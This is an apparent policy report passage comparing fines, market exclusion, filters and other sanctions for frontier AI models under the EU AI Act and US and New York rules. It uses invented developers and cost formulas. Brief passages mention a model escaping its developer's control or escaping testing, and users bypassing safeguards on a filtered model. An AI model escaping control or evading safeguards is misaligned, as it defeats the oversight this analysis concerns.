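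Cloud companies already have many of the tools for keeping a model off the market. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of a model after its release, and found that major providers already used the underlying technology for fifteen of them commercially. He made the ratings himself, though a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The technology works only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited technical skill. Checking customers' identities is also harder for companies that run models than for those that rent out computers for training, because training customers are few and large, while a popular model receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software.

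Businesses that have built a model into their own products can lose access to it without warning. Software that called Fable 5 after the shutdown received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. A company that could switch models easily might lose only some quality, but one that had tested its product only with Fable 5 would have to retest it with another model or stop selling it.

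A model can also remain available inside another company's product. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that the Italian order against ChatGPT didn't affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology. That made sense for an order about one service's use of personal data. But if the Commission wanted to remove Larkfield's model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, it would have to find every product that contained the model. It could start with Larkfield's customer records, although some customers might have resold access to others.

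### Internet blocking

A government can also order internet providers to block a service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, this way in January 2026 after people used it to create sexualised images of real women and children. Malaysia's regulator had first sent notices to xAI and X, the social network that includes Grok. It found their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report harmful images.

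One common way to block a website is to have internet providers refuse to translate its web address into the numerical address of its server. People can get around this by using a VPN or another company's translation service. Grok's account on X reportedly described the Malaysian block as easy to bypass in these ways. Users could also reach Grok inside X, which neither country blocked. Blocking X as well would have cut off a social network that many people used for other purposes.

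X limited Grok's ability to edit images of real people within days of the blocks. The blocks may not have caused the change, because British and Californian authorities had opened investigations the same week and the EU was also pressing the company. Malaysia then restored access. Indonesia followed after X made written commitments, but warned that it could block Grok again.

The AI Act doesn't give the Commission this power over general-purpose models. If a foreign provider refused to withdraw a model, the Commission would have to rely on fines, on voluntary help from other companies, or on another law.

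### Downloaded copies and internal use

None of these methods can recall a model whose weights are public. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, under a licence that let anyone copy and modify them. The Italian order could stop DeepSeek from collecting Italians' data through its chatbot, but anyone with suitable hardware could run R1 without contacting the company. A regulator might persuade a site such as Hugging Face to remove the files, but this would only make new copies harder to find. Ansari adds that further training can remove the safeguards built into a model, while controls that a cloud company runs separately can survive. Someone who runs a copy at home can remove the built-in safeguards and isn't subject to the cloud company's controls.

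A regulator can keep an open-weight model off the market only by acting before its release. Larkfield could cut off every customer of its hosted model within hours, but it could not recall weights that others had already downloaded. A regulator that suspected a serious danger would therefore need either an approval system or enough warning to issue an urgent order before the weights were published.

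A market ban covers only commercial supply, so it doesn't stop a developer from using its own model internally. Larkfield could withdraw its model from sale and continue using it to write software or help build a successor. If the model were likely to escape its developer's control or break into other systems, most of that risk would remain after the withdrawal.

The Act may still cover some internal use. Its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for a company's own use, though the definition doesn't mention models. Ansari cites legal research concluding that the Act applies to AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but he notes that nobody has worked out how to enforce those duties. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further in one respect, because it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, though not its American ones,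 from using the models.

### How the Italian ban affected programmers and investors

Italy's ban began suddenly and applied only there, so researchers could compare Italians with people elsewhere. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy, Austria and France. During the first two working days of the ban, users who listed an employer or other organisation were less likely to release a new version of a program. Their chance of doing so on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the usual rate of 2.4 percent, and then recovered. Other measures of activity showed no significant fall, and neither did releases by users who listed no organisation.

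Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper, which replaced the earlier one, found no significant change in overall output, a very different conclusion from the first. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at the four working days before the ban and the first four during it. Users in Italy did become less likely to close issues (reported bugs and requests for changes). But those with accounts created in 2017 or later became slightly more productive. Their chance of recording any output on a given day rose by about 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4 percent, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes.

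Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had given less experienced programmers faulty answers that took time to correct, or had distracted them. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. The study measures only public work on GitHub, uses account age as a proxy for experience, and covers a few days before Easter. Copilot was still available during those days. The paper also lists Google's Bard as an alternative, although Google did not open Bard to EU users until July.

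People who bypassed the ban make its effects harder to measure, because they count as banned but still had access. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of how the ban affected software development, used data from only the first week to reduce this problem. All these results concern the ChatGPT of 2023. Losing a current model that writes large parts of a company's software could be far more disruptive.

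Jeremy Bertomeu and co-authors compared the stock returns of Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI with those of less exposed ones. During the ban, the more exposed companies' returns were about 9 percent lower. Losing one chatbot for four weeks is very unlikely to have directly caused a drop that large. Investors may have expected longer or wider restrictions, or the estimate may partly reflect other news that affected the same companies. The result is therefore better evidence of investors' fears of future regulation than of the cost of a short ban.

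### Companies that stay away by choice

Developers sometimes keep products out of the EU without being ordered to. When Google expanded Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023, it left out the EU. It postponed a planned European launch in June after Ireland's privacy regulator said it had not received the company's assessment of the privacy risks. Bard arrived in July, after the regulator had obtained more privacy information and controls without issuing a formal ban. Google also agreed to report back to the regulator after three months.

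Other delays were longer. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from EU users that year, citing the Digital Markets Act. It brought them to iPhones there in spring 2025. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU in February 2025. These delays don't prove that the law made a launch impossible, because a company may also need time to translate a product or find enough computing power, and blaming regulation can help it argue for weaker rules.

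Meta tried to use its licence to exclude Europeans from some of its downloadable models. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, published that September, gave individuals living in the EU and companies based there no right to use its multimodal models directly, though they could use products that others had built with those models. Europeans could also get the files from someone outside the EU, so the licence affected companies that worried about being sued much more than individuals who didn't.

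Withholding a model can also make it harder for a regulator to examine. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. The Commission's power to demand access took effect only that August, and it applies to providers that place models on the EU market. A developer that stays out of that market can argue that the power doesn't cover it, even if people elsewhere could use its model to attack European systems.

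## Is market exclusion a better sanction than a fine?

Exclusion is the better sanction against a severe, ongoing danger, while a fine suits most breaches that are already over. Exclusion can stop people using a dangerous model, which a fine cannot. It also takes away a developer's EU sales, the same loss the developer would bear if it chose to stay out of the EU. For a developer with many European customers, that loss exceeds the AI Act's maximum fine within a few months. But exclusion hurts customers immediately, and no court can fully undo the harm if the regulator was wrong. Developers may also doubt that a regulator would exclude a model that hospitals and governments rely on.

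### The two sanctions compared

| Test | Fine | Market exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover under the AI Act | All sales in the territory for as long as the order lasts |
| Speed | Months or years | Hours for a hosted model, once the regulator has issued an order |
| Stops a continuing danger? | No | Yes for hosted models in the territory; no for downloaded copies or internal use |
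| Evidence needed | Proof of an intentional or negligent breach | A judgement about what the model might do next |
| Harm to users and dependent businesses | Little or none | Immediate, and severe if they have no substitute |
| Cost of a mistaken decision | The regulator repays the money with interest | Lost customers and lost time, for which compensation is unlikely |
| Ease of reversal | Simple | Access can return within a day, but customers may not |
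| Ease of evasion | Hard if the company has assets in the territory, though appeals can delay payment | Easier for individuals, through VPNs, resellers and copies |

How much each test matters depends on the breach. Excluding a model from the market over a late report would harm its users without stopping any danger. But if criminals are using a model to break into hospital computers, a fine imposed three years later would come too late to protect the hospitals.

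The two sanctions also need different kinds of evidence. A regulator can easily fine a company for missing a filing deadline, because the date proves the breach, but a missed deadline doesn't show whether the company's model is safe. A model could also have an alarming ability that its developer tested for and reported exactly as the law requires. The regulator would then have no breach to fine, and perhaps no legal ground for exclusion either.

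### What exclusion costs the developer

Stonemere, the invented developer with a turnover of $60 billion, earns 20 percent of it in the EU. That is $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. Two months of exclusion would therefore cost Stonemere $2 billion in revenue, more than the $1.8 billion maximum fine the Commission could impose.

The same calculation works for any developer whose maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover. If T is its turnover and s is the EU's share of it, the fine is 0.03 × T and the revenue lost each month is s × T ÷ 12. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of months until they are equal:

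0.36 ÷ s

Turnover cancels out, so only the EU's share matters.

| EU share of Stonemere's turnover | Revenue lost per month | Time until the loss equals the maximum fine | Yearly EU profit if half of revenue is profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $150 million | 12 months | $0.9 billion |
| 6 percent | $300 million | 6 months | $1.8 billion |
| 10 percent | $500 million | 3.6 months | $3 billion |
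| 20 percent | $1 billion | 1.8 months | $6 billion |
| 30 percent | $1.5 billion | 1.2 months | $9 billion |

Lost revenue overstates the damage, because Stonemere would no longer pay to run its model for Europeans. If Europe provides 20 percent of Stonemere's revenue and half of that is profit after those costs, exclusion costs the company $500 million a month and takes 3.6 months to match the maximum fine. Stonemere would lose less if it could sell the spare computing power elsewhere, and more if customers who switched to a rival never came back.

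The last column shows when Stonemere would rather leave. The Commission calculates the maximum fine on worldwide turnover, while leaving costs Stonemere only its European profit. At a 6 percent share, a maximum fine every year would equal that profit, and below 6 percent Stonemere would save money by leaving. A maximum fine every year is an extreme assumption, and leaving wouldn't cancel a fine for an earlier breach. But the costs of complying with the law would also make leaving more attractive, and a company that is close to leaving would lose little by being excluded.

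Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) warn in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that if the United Kingdom imposed requirements that developers didn't already meet elsewhere, some might abandon the British market, which is fairly small. They think companies would be more likely to adapt to the EU's rules because its market is larger.

### What it costs everyone else

A large European share makes exclusion painful for Stonemere, but it also means that many Europeans would lose the service. A fine mostly moves money from the company to the public budget, whereas exclusion takes away a useful service, and customers may bear most of that loss. Ritchie and colleagues expect competition to hold down developers' prices, so that users would capture most of the economic benefit of AI.

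Suppose Stonemere's European customers gain $2 of value, beyond the price, for every dollar they spend on the model. A month without it costs them $2 billion and Stonemere $500 million, or $2.5 billion in total. To decide whether exclusion is worth that, a regulator could compare the monthly cost, C, with the harm it expects to prevent:

q × a × H > C

Here q is the chance that the model causes a disaster in a given month, a is the share of that risk the exclusion removes, and H is the harm. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion and the exclusion removes the whole risk, exclusion is worthwhile when q is above 1 in 400.

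A European exclusion would rarely remove the whole risk. Someone could use Stonemere's model in another country to make a biological weapon, and the disease could still reach Europe. If exclusion removes only a fifth of the risk, q, the chance of disaster in a single month, must be above 1 in 80, which is extremely high.

The threshold is lower if customers have a good substitute. If Stonemere's previous model is safe and does nearly the same work, the total cost of excluding the new one might fall by nine-tenths, to $250 million a month, and the threshold would fall from 1 in 80 to 1 in 800. Nobody can measure such small probabilities precisely, but the calculation shows why excluding one model is much easier to justify than excluding everything a company sells. Exclusion makes no sense for a harmless breach, because no level of certainty makes the inequality true when H is close to zero.

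### When the regulator is wrong

If a court annuls a fine, the Commission must return the money with interest, but a company that wrongly loses access to a market has no such remedy. In 2013 the Commission blocked the American delivery company UPS from buying its Dutch rival TNT. The EU's courts later annulled that decision because of a procedural error, but by then FedEx had bought TNT. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion in damages, and the EU's General Court rejected the claim in 2022. AI models age quickly, so a developer wrongly excluded for six months could lose customers to rivals and, like UPS, fail to win compensation.

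The American order against Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an exclusion was justified. Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). It says its own tests showed that weaker models could write the same attack code. If so, the danger remained during the 18 days that the government kept the product off the market.

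Excluding a safe model can cause harm that no court can reverse, and so can leaving a dangerous one on sale. The risk of irreversible errors therefore favours short exclusions with a fixed review date. A two-week suspension while experts test the model costs far less than an indefinite ban, and it limits the damage from either mistake.

A fine is a better sanction than market exclusion when the uncertainty is about what the law covers rather than how dangerous a model is. Punto Informatico suggests that the Commission's broad reading of the AI Act, under which the law covers a model that escapes from testing, could lead to its first legal clashes with developers. If the Commission fined a developer and lost the case, it would repay the money, and customers would have kept their service throughout.

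### Would a regulator carry out the threat?

A threat of exclusion influences Stonemere only if the company believes the regulator would accept the consequences. Those consequences grow with time. Few organisations depend on a model in its first week, but two years later a hospital group may use it to summarise patient records and a tax office to answer letters, and both may have reduced the staff who once did that work. If the Commission then threatens withdrawal, Stonemere can reasonably expect health ministers to object before the company has to.

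Ritchie and colleagues warn that many applications may come to rely on a few companies' models, and compare the resulting weakness to that of the largest banks. The comparison also applies to sanctions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators could not easily threaten to close a big bank, because its failure would have damaged many others. Governments responded partly by making large banks plan how they could close without wider harm.

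The equivalent for AI would be to require essential services to keep a tested substitute ready. Banks and insurers in the EU already need exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions, under a law that has applied since January 2025. Extending this to hospitals and public offices would cost money, and the substitute might have the same fault as the original. But it would reduce the harm from both accidental failures and exclusion, and make the regulator's threat to exclude a supplier more believable.

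The Fable 5 order came in unusually favourable conditions for a government, because the model had been public for only three days and its customers could return to an older one. Even so, within two days the European Commission said that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The Commission objected to Europeans losing access that Americans were supposed to keep, so it could still support excluding an unsafe model for everyone. But a developer facing a European exclusion order would surely cite how quickly the Commission had wanted access back.

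The threat of exclusion is most believable just after release, when the regulator has the least evidence about how the model behaves. By the time real incidents have produced good evidence, the model may be too widely used to remove. Testing before release would help by giving the regulator evidence before people depend on the model.

Defenders of exclusion can reply that a maximum sanction is useful even if regulators almost never impose it. By the logic of the enforcement pyramid, companies accept a warning or a fine because they know exclusion could follow. Even a small chance of exclusion can deter a company. Six months of exclusion would cost Stonemere $3 billion in profit. If it saw a 10 percent chance of that, the expected cost would be $300 million, more than the $200 million it gains by skipping its safety evaluation.

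That reply is sound as long as the company's estimate stays around 10 percent. If the estimate falls to 5 percent, the expected cost is $150 million and skipping the evaluation becomes profitable. A regulator that never uses its strongest sanction, or publicly backs down after threatening it, gives companies reason to lower their estimate. Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia have each cut off a popular chatbot, but none of those chatbots was essential to running a hospital. Short, narrow exclusions would keep the threat more believable than a total ban that everyone expects the regulator to avoid.

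### Retaliation from the United States

Because most frontier developers are American, the Commission must also consider how the US government would respond. The dispute over EU technology rules began long before the first AI Act case. In September 2025, when the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over online advertising, President Trump threatened a trade investigation to cancel the penalty. That December, after the fine on X, the US Trade Representative's office named European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the United States. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

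The threats grew in 2026. In June, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, though that dispute was about tax (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, American lawmakers urged him to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act under Section 301 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Section 301 is part of a 1974 law that lets the US government impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair.

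On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The News International's *Trump orders EU trade probe over $1B Google fine* (2026) divides this into €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers in the Play Store. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced a Section 301 investigation. He promised that the penalties would be "entirely reversed". Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said real dialogue was possible only "during a ceasefire", according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*.

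It is unclear whether that investigation ever formally opened. On 25 November the US proposed tariffs of up to 15 percent on EU goods, but the reason it gave was excess manufacturing capacity, not technology rules. The rate could rise to 20 percent if the US finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory (National Law Review, *Tariff-ied!*, 2026). A Commission spokesman rejected the American findings and said the EU expected the US to respect the 15 percent ceiling in their 2025 trade agreement (quoted in Frankl, *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*, 2026).

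Those extra 5 percentage points could matter more than any fine. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, and at that volume the higher rate would add as much as €27 billion a year in tariffs. American importers would pay the tariff, but European exporters would lose sales or have to cut their prices. Most of the companies harmed would have nothing to do with AI, and they would have good reason to lobby against an exclusion order.

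There is limited evidence that this pressure has changed Commission decisions. Press reports said that objections from the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, held up the Google advertising fine in September 2025, but the Commission announced it a few days later. Before the Commission fined Apple and Meta in April 2025, reports said it wanted modest penalties to avoid a confrontation. Both fines were small compared with the legal maximum, although officials could also justify this by how recently the Digital Markets Act had taken effect. The July 2026 fine on Google was about 0.25 percent of its parent company's yearly revenue, also far below the 10 percent ceiling.

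After the July threats, the Commission still sent its first requests under the AI Act and prepared proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg warned that the proceedings could escalate tensions with the US. The possible delay until January would bring the decision close to the US tariff hearings, which start on 25 January 2027, but no report has linked the two. Nobody outside the Commission can see the cases it chose not to open, so the public record probably understates any effect of the threats.

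All these decisions were fines or requests for information. Excluding a leading American model would provoke the US much more, and it could retaliate in kind. In June the US showed that it can cut Europeans off from American models. Losing that access would be particularly damaging if the EU had just excluded one of the alternatives.

### Measures between a fine and full exclusion

A regulator can often remove most of a danger without taking the whole model off the market. The narrower measures that do this each put a different part of the cost on the developer.

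Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 disables one capability by passing each blocked request to an older model, so users keep everything else. The Commission could demand a similar fix under Article 93 once an evaluation had raised a serious concern. It would need staff who can check whether determined users can get around such a filter.

The regulator must also know when a filter is enough and when a model should be withdrawn. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much new ability it gives the user, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A method that scores low on all four might need only a filter, while a widely known one that enables many serious attacks might justify withdrawal. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes its own incident look minor, but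 a regulator could adopt the idea and set its own thresholds.

**Limiting access to vetted users.** Washington approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls. Vetted access suits a model whose dangerous ability is also valuable, since security teams can use it to find flaws before criminals do. But officials then decide which companies get an advantage over their competitors, so the conditions for approval should be public and concern safety. According to Fortune (2026), the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean almost anything.

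**Suspending new releases.** A regulator could let a developer keep serving its existing models but bar it from launching another until it fixed the breach. Customers would keep the tools they already use, so their dependence on them would not make the threat less credible. If a new model would increase Stonemere's revenue by 10 percent, each month of delay would cost it $100 million in European sales. A suspension would not address a danger in a model already on sale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a permanent version, in which regulators authorise high-risk models only after independent tests and can require more tests or safeguards first.

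Belfield also proposes making access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance. This would work best for a government that controls the chips or the data centres, which favours the United States over the EU. It depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power to train, and it would not affect models already trained.

**Exclusion from public procurement.** Public bodies in the EU can already refuse bids from a company guilty of grave professional misconduct, normally for up to three years. The company can regain eligibility by showing that it has corrected the problem. Exclusion does not affect private customers. Its weakness is that thousands of separate authorities make these decisions, and officials who rely on a model have little desire to punish its supplier.

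If a regulator could charge Stonemere daily penalties until it complied, the company would pay about $240 million a month at the Digital Markets Act's maximum rate. That is nearly half the profit it would lose through exclusion, and its customers would keep their service. For a breach that poses no immediate danger, daily penalties are probably the best way to make a company act, and they are the most useful power missing from the AI Act.

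### Which sanction fits which breach

| Breach | First response | If the company still does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing paperwork | An order with a deadline | A daily penalty where the law allows one, otherwise a fine |
| False statement to the regulator | A fine larger than the company gained by it | A heavier fine, and penalties for responsible individuals where the law allows |
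| Skipped safety test, with no sign of danger | A fine and a demand to run the test | Suspension of new releases |
| Refusal to let evaluators examine a model | A short deadline, then a fine | Access for vetted users only, until the evaluation is complete |
| Severe risk without adequate safeguards | Immediate restriction or withdrawal | Action by cloud hosts and app stores where the law allows, and a fine |

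The sanction for late paperwork should grow with the delay, because the regulator mainly wants the document. False statements need a heavier sanction, because every later step depends on accurate information and a company that doesn't expect to be caught will lie unless the fine is much larger than the gain. Excluding a safe model from the market would punish customers for the company's lie. But if the lie concerned a dangerous ability, the regulator would have to treat the case as a severe risk until it had tested the model.

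A skipped test is the hardest case, because nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous. The regulator should consider what the test was for. If Larkfield had skipped a test of how well its model writes code, a fine would be enough. But it skipped a biological-weapons test on a model more powerful than its last, so a regulator would have good reason to restrict the model for the six weeks the test takes, provided customers could use the older version in the meantime.

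When a model poses a severe risk, the Commission should order the developer to restrict or withdraw it first and impose any fine later, because there may be only days to prevent the harm, while the Commission has years to prove the breach. The order should state exactly what the developer must do to have the order lifted, and set a date for reviewing the evidence. If the developer is about to publish the model's weights, the Commission has to issue the order before publication.

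## Who pays for a new AI regulator?

Taxpayers have paid for nearly all AI supervision so far. From January 2027, New York will charge the largest frontier developers for the cost of supervising them, much as the EU already charges the largest online platforms. Developers could easily afford such a fee, which would take only a few hundredths of a percent of their revenue. The harder tasks are writing a formula that survives a court challenge and winning political support for a charge that would fall mainly on American companies.

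### What the existing bodies spend

The best-known figures are the starting budgets of the EU's AI Office (€46.5 million) and the UK's AI Security Institute (£100 million). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the two in autumn 2025. The UK institute's budget has since changed to about £66 million a year.

The AI Office is part of a Commission department, so the EU budget has no single line for it, but its cost can be roughly estimated from its staff numbers. Transformer counted more than 125 staff, with another 35 planned by the end of 2025. If each person costs €200,000 a year, including office space, equipment and support, 160 people would cost €32 million a year. Computing power and outside contracts would add to that.

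In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the federal government but cannot penalise developers. In 2024 Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million. The money comes from the budget of the government's standards agency, which also does much other work.

New York's budget includes $10.4 million to carry out the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report that doesn't name the budget document. The money is for computer systems and a team, whose final size the state had not yet announced.

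These bodies do different work, so a larger budget doesn't mean stronger enforcement. The UK institute appears to have the most money of the four, yet it can't order a developer to do anything.

### Four ways to pay

| Source | Who controls the sum | Stability | Influence it gives the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | The legislature | Fairly steady, but a new government can cut it | Developers have no direct hold, though they can lobby over the budget |
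| Supervisory fees | The regulator, within limits set by law | Steady while the payers stay in the market | Payers can contest their bills, threaten to leave or bargain over how the regulator uses the money |
| Retained penalties | Regulators and courts, case by case | Very unstable | Little, but the regulator gains from cases that bring in money |
| Donations | The donor | Ends when the gift runs out | The donor can attach conditions or refuse to renew |

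A regulator funded by general taxation doesn't rely on developers for money, so they can't put pressure on it by withholding payment. But it does rely on politicians, who can change its purpose as well as its budget. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI and gave it a mission centred on innovation and national security.

Fines that a regulator keeps are a poor way to pay permanent staff. The regulator collects nothing if it deters every breach, and when it does fine a company, it may wait years for the money while the company appeals. New York would have to win the maximum fine for five violations every year to cover $10.4 million. But in the EU, a single fine of $180 million on Stonemere, a tenth of the maximum, could pay for a 200-person office for about four years.

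A regulator that keeps its penalties also has a reason to choose profitable cases over important ones. The economists Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson found that police seized more property in drug cases when they could keep more of it, and that local governments took back part of the gain by cutting police budgets. An AI regulator with the same incentive might pursue a rich company for filing a document late before it pursues a poorer one for skipping a safety test.

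Most governments keep fines out of their regulators' budgets. The Commission's fines go into the EU's general budget, and Ireland's privacy fines go to the national treasury. Illinois is a partial exception, since its penalties go into a fund that the Attorney General uses. The UK's data-protection authority can keep up to £7.5 million a year from fines, but only for agreed legal costs. Restricting the money to legal costs seems sensible, because those costs rise when a regulator takes on a company that can afford a long court case.

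### New York's bill to developers

New York's RAISE Act gives the job of administering it to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the department charges large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but pay none of these costs.

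The Act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose eight developers register, with combined revenue of $200 billion, and the office costs $10.4 million a year. Equal shares would be $1.3 million each. If the department instead split the cost in proportion to revenue, Larkfield, with $2 billion, would pay $104,000, and Stonemere, with $60 billion, would pay about $3.1 million. The bills would be small either way, but Larkfield's would be more than twelve times as large under equal shares.

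Revenue isn't obviously fair either. If the department also counted affiliates' revenue, a group that earns most of its money from advertising or online shopping could pay far more than a specialist AI company with riskier models. Charging by the number of models or the hours spent on each company would match the department's workload more closely. But hourly charges might discourage developers from volunteering information, because any questions it prompted would add to their bills.

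The Act sets no billing date. WRFA, a local radio station, reports that developers must register by 1 January 2027 and pay assessments. They can't pay until the department tells them how much they owe. The department already recovers its costs from banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies. It bills cryptocurrency companies each quarter based on estimated costs, then makes a final adjustment once it knows what it spent. DIGIT can adopt rules to carry out the Act, so it could copy that system.

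A developer that doesn't pay its bill faces a weak sanction. The $1,000 daily penalty doesn't apply to unpaid bills. Instead, DIGIT can levy an amount equal to the sum owed. If that only means collecting the original debt, a company loses little by paying late. The Act also doesn't specify how the state would stop a developer from operating in New York without paying.

The assessments can't pay for everything New York plans to do, because AI developers owe only the costs of the RAISE Act. DIGIT will also work on other kinds of digital safety, according to EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*. Developers could also object to paying for the Attorney General's new AI unit, because it brings lawsuits rather than administering the Act. The staff who read the filings may therefore have steady funding from industry, while the lawyers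 who sue over them depend on taxes.

New York's legislature will also keep some control over DIGIT, because the state constitution requires it to authorise spending from state funds, including money from fees. A reluctant legislature could keep the office small even though developers would pay for a larger one.

### A donor's gift to the state

New York is relying on donations for much of its technical work. Its Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will evaluate advanced models and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. Donors led by Tom Secunda gave $30 million of the centre's $55 million and the state gave the other $25 million, the State University of New York announced in January (SUNY, 2026).

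Secunda co-founded Bloomberg LP, a financial-data company. It isn't a frontier developer, so the gift is much safer than one from OpenAI or Anthropic would be. But Secunda, who leads the donors to the centre, also chairs the board of Empire AI, the consortium whose computers the centre will use, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. The state could reduce any concern by publishing the terms of the gift and keeping donors out of decisions about which models to test.

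The centre also has less money for staff than it seems, because the state's $25 million is a capital investment, which normally pays for buildings and equipment. If the centre spent the $30 million gift evenly over five years, it could employ 30 people full-time at $200,000 each. Most of the 80 researchers mentioned in CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* are therefore probably academics whose universities already pay them. When the gift runs out, the state will have to find new money or DIGIT will lose its reviewers.

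Money doesn't give the centre access to unreleased models. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Empire AI has about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private money, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026). Even with Empire AI's computers, researchers would have to rely on Larkfield's own account of a model it hadn't released.

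### How the EU charges online platforms

The AI Act contains no supervisory fee for providers of general-purpose models, but the Digital Services Act has one for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year the Commission estimates its supervision costs and divides them by users. If C is the total cost, u is a service's average monthly users and U is the total for all the services, the starting fee is

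C × u ÷ U

No provider pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net profit from the preceding financial year. If this cap lowers one provider's fee, the other providers cover the difference. The table shows how the Commission would divide a cost of €50 million among three invented platforms.

| Platform | Monthly users | Starting fee | Yearly profit | Ceiling | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
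| Northway | 300 million | €30 million | €100 billion | €50 million | €40 million |
| Calder | 150 million | €15 million | €20 billion | €10 million | €10 million |
| Penrose | 50 million | €5 million | None | €0 | €0 |

Northway has 60 percent of the users and pays 80 percent of the bill. Penrose pays nothing because it made no profit, even if its service causes the Commission the most work.

The Commission set the first fees in November 2023, at about €45 million in total. Meta and TikTok challenged theirs in court. Meta argued that loss-making companies paid nothing even if they had many users, so others paid a disproportionate amount.

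On 10 September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for both companies on procedural grounds. The Digital Services Act requires the Commission to set out its calculation method in a delegated act, a type of regulation that Parliament and the member states can block. The Commission had instead put its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions. The court held that this method was an essential part of the calculation and belonged in the delegated act.

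The companies didn't get their money back immediately, because the court kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgment became final so that the Commission could correct the problem. The Commission called the fix a formal correction and said it would put the method in a delegated act and issue new decisions.

New York could face a similar challenge. If DIGIT billed developers under a formula it had never adopted as a rule, they could argue that it had skipped the required procedure. DIGIT would be safer if it published the formula, took comments and formally adopted it before sending the first bill. A court defeat would be more damaging for DIGIT than for the Commission, because a small new office has less money to fall back on.

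### What a fee on AI developers would cost

Suppose the EU wanted 200 people to supervise frontier models. At a full cost of €200,000 each, they would cost €40 million a year. If the developers had combined revenue of €150 billion, a fee of about 0.03 percent of revenue would cover this. A developer with revenue of €60 billion would pay €16 million, less than a hundredth of its maximum fine under the AI Act. One with €2 billion would pay about €530,000. Even if each employee cost twice as much, the rate would be only about 0.05 percent.

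Copying the platform fee could leave the EU short of money, because that fee is capped at a share of profit. If the developers in this example made a 10 percent profit, or €15 billion, a cap of 0.05 percent of profit would limit the total fee to €7.5 million. They would have to make €80 billion in profit to pay the full €40 million. A young developer that spends everything it earns on computing power would pay nothing.

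Large technology groups could fill the gap. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so the most it could be charged would be $50 million, enough to pay for the whole office. But Alphabet would then be paying to supervise its loss-making rivals, and Meta went to court over much the same complaint.

Dividing the regulator's bill among developers by their number of users would also work badly for AI models. A business customer may count as one user while its own product serves millions of people, and the developer may not know how many. Revenue from general-purpose models would be a better basis, although companies that build AI into their other products would need clear accounting rules. A minimum charge could apply to developers with little revenue but enormous computing power.

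### Three decades of drug-approval fees

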